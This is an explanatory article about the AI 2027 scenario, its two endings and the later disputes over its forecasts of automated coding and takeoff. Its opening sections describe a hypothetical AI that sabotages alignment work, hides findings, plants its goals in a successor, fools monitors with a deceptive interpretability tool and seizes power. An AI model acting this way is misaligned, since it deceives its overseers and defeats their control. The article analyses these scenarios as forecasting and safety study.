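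Agent-4 does not try to escape. Lifland told AXRP that a runaway system would have far less computing power than the AIs still inside the companies, and people might catch it. If it stays and seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to give Agent-5 aims that serve Agent-4. Meanwhile, it deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it.

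When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. OpenBrain also has probes, detectors trained to recognise the internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour. They suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, even when its task gives it no reason to, but they are prone to false alarms. The alignment team has also deliberately created misaligned models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or correct them. This makes a clean test result less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned.

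The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a system that people can understand, even if the new system is less capable. The company's leaders hesitate because all the evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind.

In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious and Congress issues subpoenas, but AI 2027 assumes that Congress and the courts would be too slow and too poorly informed to stop the company. The government creates an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 some extra safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

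### The race ending

In the ending that the authors wrote first and thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model slightly, and the warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 has become more cautious. When weaker models flag some of its research as suspicious and people ask for an explanation, it gives them needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team writes more memos, which the company ignores.

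Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. People can still read the code that Agent-5 writes, but they can't understand it. The better monitors cost more to run than Agent-5 itself, so OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. Agent-5 also builds a tool that appears to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test, and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

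China is now three months behind, and its safety experts have frightened its leader. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027. After that, people gradually hand over power because Agent-5 is so useful. It advises officials, manages the loss of jobs, and directs the construction of robot factories and weapons. China does the same with its own AI, and each government cites the other as its reason. In 2029, the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a shared successor called Consensus-1. Both AIs are misaligned and design Consensus-1 to serve themselves. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

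Extinction is less certain than the loss of control that comes before it. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since it would have to give up very little to keep people alive. He thought many of the other authors' estimates were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which requires only two of the ten voters to switch sides. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, forcing them to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before.

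The enlarged team isolates versions of Agent-4 saved in earlier weeks and asks each one the same questions about its research. The versions contradict each other. The team discovers that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret how AI models work internally, and had hidden the results so that it could use them to control its successor. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

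They replace it with Safer-1, which reasons in English. The researchers do not reward it for reasoning that looks nice, because that could teach it to hide its real reasoning. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that time. It is still misaligned, but people would notice if it tried to plot. The researchers train many more models, read the reasoning of each to see how it has gone wrong, and adjust the training. By January 2028, this produces Safer-2, which is aligned and has readable reasoning.

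OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. To make up for this, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the five American projects closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. By February 2028, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and China's best model has one of 150.

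The race then continues, and people lose track of the work again. In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. AIs wrote most of its safety tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but the company refuses because China is close behind. Fortunately, Safer-4 is aligned. China's AI is misaligned and secretly agrees to betray its government in return for some of the resources in space. By 2030, China has had a bloodless coup, most people are rich, and a small group of executives and officials controls the AIs that run the world.

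Several decisions in the weeks after the vote separate the two endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee decides that circumstantial evidence is enough reason to slow down. OpenBrain then stops the copies from coordinating and lets outsiders examine them. It accepts a much slower model because people can read its reasoning, and the president finds enough computing power to make up for the delay. The good outcome also requires luck. Lifland says the authors tried to write an ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a politically realistic way to do so. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

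### Where the figures and the plot came from

*AI 2027* came with numerical forecasts, but not all of its plot was derived from them. Lifland said that the authors did most of the work on computing power early and used it directly. The forecasts of dates and acceleration came later and mostly explained what the authors already believed, because moving the plot by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. The date for automated coding comes from AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The group revised that forecast after critics found problems with it.

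For the period after coding is automated, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power. It then simulates how a rising progress multiplier would shorten that time. A "superhuman coder" matches a company's best coder but works 30 times faster, and the company can afford 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for all AI research, so a company would do better with these systems alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The table gives the median estimates.

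| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier during the step | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

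The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher illustrates how rough these estimates are. Kokotajlo and Lifland began by listing the ways in which such a system would help and multiplying the effects together. This gave 417, which they thought was too high. They then tried a different calculation:

- Speeding up every researcher 30 times leaves each with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Adjusting the results of small informal polls, they guessed that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be. Since 30 × 0.22 is about 7, they started with a multiplier of 7.
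- They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 3.
- Eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. Using half of the median answer, they multiplied by about 2.5.
- Identical copies share the same blind spots, so they roughly halved the result.

This calculation gave 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Another estimate, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

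The uncertainty grows with each step. The forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, assuming a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, but its 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the median. In December 2025, the group added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which it considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence.

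The next table matches the plot to the six links and gives the main basis for each.

| Link | What happens in the story | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals fear falling behind | OpenBrain races DeepCent, and the theft of Agent-2 narrows its lead | Judgement, with models of computing power and security |
| 2. They automate AI research | Agent-3 takes over coding and Agent-4 takes over almost everything else | A model that extrapolates from coding tasks |
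| 3. Progress accelerates | The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 50 in under two years | A model built on small surveys and guesses |
| 4. People check a falling share | AIs check other AIs, whose reasoning people can't read | Judgement |
| 5. Misalignment goes unseen or tolerated | People find evidence against Agent-4, and the committee keeps using it | Judgement about the AI's aims; judgement and war games about the committee |
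| 6. AI systems gain irreversible power | Governments hand control to Agent-5 and then to Consensus-1 | Judgement and war games |

The war games can support only the later part of the plot, since they begin in April 2027. Their outcomes also varied widely. Cyberattacks happened in every game, but the AI was aligned in some and misaligned in others, governments sometimes left everything to the leading company, and a few games ended in a world war. The games informed the scenario's account of how officials might behave, but they don't show that a real committee would probably vote to continue.

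AI 2027 has a single dominant company partly because of when work on it began. Lifland recalled that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead in early 2024. The race looked closer by publication, but changing the number of companies would have affected the whole story. He thought a closer race could put more pressure on each company but would also leave more centres of power to restrain one another.

The alignment forecast has the weakest basis. Lifland said he and his co-authors made Agent-4 misaligned largely because most of them already expected something like that, and that he was confused about how likely alignment was to succeed. They listed many goals such a system might have and chose one that he recalled thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

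The story also assumes that careful checking can reveal misalignment. When OpenBrain slows down, its researchers expose Agent-4 within weeks, and they can tell from Safer-1's reasoning that Safer-1 is misaligned too. If Agent-4 had been able to keep its lies consistent under questioning, the researchers might have heard only reassuring answers during the slowdown and failed to expose it.

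## 2025 to August 2026: the dispute over the dates

Much of the most detailed criticism of AI 2027 was about its dates. The dates matter because they determine how long people have to find better ways of checking AI systems. Critics could also check the forecast for automated coding themselves, because it came with data and computer code. The argument that the race could lead to a takeover doesn't depend on the dates, since a company could lose track of its AI researchers in 2040 as easily as in 2027.

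### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

Eli Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch built the original timelines model with Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard. It predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that matches the company's best coder but works 30 times as fast. Their simpler method extended a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published in March 2025.

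METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic used a stricter version, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. When they wrote, the longest time horizon by this measure was 15 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024. The 3.5-month figure rested on few data points, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

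They also had to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real jobs, and because the people METR timed were not always experts and did not already know the code. On problems from METR's own software, these people took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain it.

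At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes just over 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the trend gets there in about six years, in 2031. But AI Futures Project also allowed for a "superexponential" trend, which grows faster than exponentially because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

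4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | About 8 years of work | 72 | 36.7 |
| 20 | About 131 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | About 134,000 years of work | 135 | 43.1 |
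| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the first five doublings, but it moves the date for Lifland's ten-year requirement by about three years. Lifland gave the steady and accelerating trends a 45% chance each and a slowing trend 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10% respectively.

The model then brought the date forward again, because AI would increasingly help with the research. Lifland assumed the progress multiplier would rise from about 1.1 to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder existed, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5. With these speed-ups, both got a median of 2027.

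### Adding up the gaps

Lifland preferred a second method, which tried to account for the differences between tests and real work one at a time. It began with RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks such as writing a script to train a model. The forecasters expected that around 2026, AI would match the best person's score after eight hours on each task. They then listed what such a system would still lack and guessed how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each gap. These are their median guesses.

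| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
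| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Only the time-horizon and cost figures relied on much data. For the third gap, Lifland first guessed that removing one kind of feedback would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work has much less feedback than that, and then took 10% to 50% of the result, because a system that could manage huge projects would already have solved part of the problem. He asked a chatbot to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and used that because it seemed about right.

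This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Each then adjusted for events outside the model, and their overall medians became 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it had added about a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or companies might have setbacks or not fully prioritize superhuman coders. The forecasts published alongside AI 2027 already differed by up to five years, and all three were later than the date in the story.

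### titotal takes the model apart

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast, after reading the write-up and the code. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo posted a short answer at the time and a much longer one that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

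titotal's main objection was to the accelerating curve. The write-up had given little reason to expect a curve of this kind and no reason for the figure of 10%, which the model treated as certain. One of its arguments was that companies now released their systems sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it really was, so it counted against acceleration, and the forecasters withdrew it. Another argument was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The recent quickening of METR's trend could also be a blip, or a move to a faster but steady rate.

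Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their case had been underdeveloped, but after more thought they concluded that they should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%. They argued that a future AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since there would be no length at which it started to fail. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must steepen before then. METR had made the same argument in its own paper. Lifland and Kokotajlo also argued that very long tasks mostly require planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

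The argument from infinity is strong, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to steepen or how sharply, and the date depends on both. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be, then working out what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling should take about 7% less time than the last for tasks between hours and weeks long, and 30% less for tasks between weeks and years long. By these estimates, the published curve bent too much at first and too little later. He still used the same type of curve in the next model, with a median of 8%, because he could not find a better one that was as simple.

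The forecast depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months if each doubling is 15% shorter, 45 months if it is 10% shorter, and 90 months if it is 5% shorter.

titotal also noticed that the starting point was missing from this calculation. Since all the doublings together take 45 months, the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI systems can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond tasks. One reader tried 15 nanoseconds in the published code, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

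Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If AI systems could do only tasks of just under four minutes, they would be two doublings short of 15 minutes. On an accelerating curve, those doublings would take 5.6 and 5 months, so the time horizon would reach infinity about ten and a half months later than if it had started at 15 minutes. This answers the objection in principle, but the published code treated the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate inputs, so a user who changed only the starting horizon would get the strange result without warning.

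### Running the model backwards

When titotal ran the forecast backwards and included the effect of AI help, the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data badly. The model also implied a progress multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down.

The cause was a bug that set the multiplier for research speed at 3.06 instead of 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, so the model greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. Fixing it pushed the median date about nine months later. The fix also made the accelerating curve fit past results well, while the steady curve now fitted the earliest results worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the good fit largely to luck because they had not checked it before publishing. They didn't think the past fit should count for much either way, since METR's trend had few data points and combined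 three sets of tasks.

With so little data, many other curves also fit. titotal fitted two of them, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 results, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a time horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six possible futures. If METR's long-run trend continued, AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster pace since 2024 continued, the dates would be mid-2027 and mid-2029. If progress levelled off, as it does on most tests, AI would never meet either requirement. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

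The AI 2027 team apologised for a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from its timelines model. The graph had illustrated AI 2027's story, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had later shared versions of it on which new AI results seemed to support the forecast. Lifland had meant to replace the curve but ran out of time. The group later found that a bug had also made the curve rise faster in 2025 than the model did. Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that the new results would have looked even better against the real model.

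titotal had a similar complaint about RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code never used it, because each forecaster had entered a personal estimate of the date instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo clarified the text and defended the practice of adjusting a trend by judgement.

Peter Johnson, another critic, had prompted a separate set of changes in May 2025. The most important change allowed for software improvements getting harder to find, which made the date in the simpler method 13 months later. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in that method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

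### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal's conclusion was about more than one model. In physics, titotal wrote, people want strong theoretical reasons or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on a model, and this one had neither. Yet people were making life decisions because of AI 2027. titotal declined to offer alternative dates and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

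Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, has a large upfront cost and benefits spread over a career. A student who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving before graduation may reasonably still go, but one who ignores the question as too speculative has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. Lifland also thought that "extreme uncertainty" was too vague to guide anyone. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the short forecasts of people who work at AI companies, and the two call for very different plans.

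This is a good reason to make a forecast, but for the accelerating curve, the model added fairly little to the forecasters' intuitions. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 10% figure and the chance that it applied, and the model calculated what those guesses implied. That is useful for finding inconsistencies, and publishing the calculation let titotal and Johnson find errors that a bare guess of "around 2028" would have hidden. But the 2027 median was not a measurement of the trend. There was a stronger case for preparing for a superhuman coder in 2027 than for expecting one, since even the corrected model gave a 30% chance of one by the end of that year.

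### December 2025: a new model and a later date

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast predicts when a company will have an "automated coder", a system that can do the work of its entire coding staff. This is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder because the system does not have to be 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

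The group also used the new model to date the old milestone. With Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because of the bug and partly because software improvements get harder to find. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in companies' computing power and staff. The rest came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons.

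The group said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had, so the later date mainly reflected corrections to the forecasters' April reasoning. Lifland added about a year and a half to the new model's date, largely to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had made a similar adjustment in April and was glad he had.

Kokotajlo was uneasy about depending so heavily on METR's trend. With his inputs, a steady trend would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 at the faster recent pace. Nobody knew whether the necessary time horizon was a month or a hundred years. Longer tasks were also getting so expensive to create and time that he feared METR would give up measuring by 2027. He would have preferred regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, but there were none. He also thought progress was more likely than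 not to slow in the next year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning as quickly as they had since 2024.

### Grading the story's first year

By then, people could also compare AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored each numerical prediction by how fast events had moved relative to the story, with 0.5 meaning half as fast. It combined the scores by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%, and reported that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

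The results differed considerably between categories. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the original model but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. The graders found that most of the story's descriptions were also on pace, including its account of AI assistants that impress in demonstrations but struggle to find regular users.

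The result depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the scores. Taking the predictions individually, without grouping them, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. The story's 2027 begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the events of 2027 would begin 32 months after publication, in December 2027, while at 84% they would begin in May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

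If the 65% pace continued, the events that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, which shifted the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In July 2026, they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. These estimates are based only on the part of the scenario in which people still direct the research, so they provide some evidence about when coding will be automated but almost none about the speed of progress afterwards.

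### 2026: the dates move closer again

The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared by spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its test, and new systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Both men had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

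Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons doubled steadily every four months, this change alone would make the forecast date about six months earlier. It rested on his judgement of one system's quality, the kind of judgement titotal had objected to, though the forecasters now had much more capable systems to judge.

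In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts less dependent on time horizons. Their favourite method now used coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

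This method has a clearer endpoint, because forecasters who disagree about whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month or a hundred years can agree much more closely on the uplift it would provide. It also doesn't need a curve that rises to infinity. But the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave estimates that averaged 4.

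That disagreement affects the date less than the doubling time does. If the other two inputs stay the same, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. If the true doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. The main source for the doubling time is again Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo argued that people who always exaggerate by the same amount would still reveal the trend. But he used a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

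Lifland and colleagues combined this method with the one based on time horizons and another based on AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because each method only sets the level of capability needed for an automated coder, and the same model then predicts when AI will reach it. Lifland and colleagues also estimated that events were now moving at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace.

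The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians from April 2025 to August 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first two rows understate how far the dates moved back during 2025, because an automated coder is the easier milestone. The forecasts are also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed pause would not prove them wrong.

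### Why other experts give later dates

AI academics gave much later dates in a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites. Their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the similar-sounding milestone of machines that could fully automate every occupation. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would have a given chance of being reached. AI Futures Project concluded that most experts had not thought much about such forecasts and that it had to make its own.

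Both milestones also require much more than coding. An automated coder has to replace the programmers at one AI company, while machines that could automate every occupation would also have to do the work of lawyers, teachers and therapists. A single occupation that was hard to automate would be enough to delay the date.

A forecaster could therefore expect automated coding in 2028 and machines that outperform people at every task in 2047 without contradiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much smaller gap. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after full coding automation, and Lifland expected it about two years after. If automated research speeds up much less than they expect, they could be right about when AI takes over coding but wrong by decades about later milestones.

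## 2025 to 2026: whether automated research would keep accelerating

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligence to follow automated coding within about two years because they expect each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Companies can't build chips and data centres nearly that fast, so most of the progress would have to come from better software. Josephson (2025) wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the rapid takeoff in AI 2027 may depend on whether better software can deliver that much progress.

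Better AI adds to the research effort, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more effort. AI 2027's forecast included both effects. Its last step was five times as hard as the one before but took half the time, because the progress multiplier had risen about tenfold. If the multiplier had risen only threefold, the last step would have taken longer than the one before.

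### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation describe this balance with a short formula. Let A be the level of a company's software, so that A doubles when the company can get the same results with half the computation. Let R be its research effort. Then:

Growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, growth falls by 29% each time A doubles.

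While people do the research, R depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A, and leaving out a constant, gives:

Growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

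Suppose that A's first doubling takes 4.5 months and that β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 6.7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7.2% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Months it takes if λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 11th | 2.25 | 9 |
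| 21st | 1.1 | 18 |
| 31st | 0.6 | 36 |

With r at 1.2, progress would take five years to become ten times as fast, and the software would have to improve about ten-billion-fold along the way. The software might well reach its limits before then, so an r slightly above 1 is not enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore also models the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the falling value of extra researchers who work in parallel.

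Even with an r below 1, progress could be fast for a while, because it could start at a very high speed before slowing. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match top researchers, the chips of a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.4, growth would become about 16 times as fast. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, but the first year would still bring about 20 doublings, or seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. This assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds the AI researchers back.

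The formula also treats better AI as more AI. This works when software becomes cheaper to run, but applying it to smarter software means assuming that gains in ability are equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. A million mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, in which case the formula understates the effect of smarter systems.

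### What past research suggests about r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation, even if hardware stayed the same. The outcome depends largely on r, which researchers can estimate from history. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing effort must have exactly offset growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles while the level of software, A, quadruples, r is 2.

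In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a paper for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 but were very uncertain. The 90% range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, and the ranges for the other two fields included values well below 1.

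Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how fast an explosion might be. They averaged the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that software would first double in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. This holds only if r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

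The average λ is suspiciously high. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since doubling the number of researchers should at most double their output. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would only delay the tenfold pace from about 17 months to about 23.

The estimates of r are a bigger problem. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. For example, many language models use a technique called residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that companies were using much more computing power during the same years. Some apparent software gains may have depended on that extra computing power, because certain improvements help large models far more than small ones. Correcting for this would lower r, but counting gains from post-training, which most estimates leave out, would raise it.

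Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models had become about three times as efficient each year. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give an r of just under 1. Ho and Whitfill concluded that little more could be learned from historical statistics, and recommended experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

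### Chips for experiments

A company that automates its researchers still has the same number of chips to test their ideas on. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without extra experiments.

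*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) showed that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. When σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

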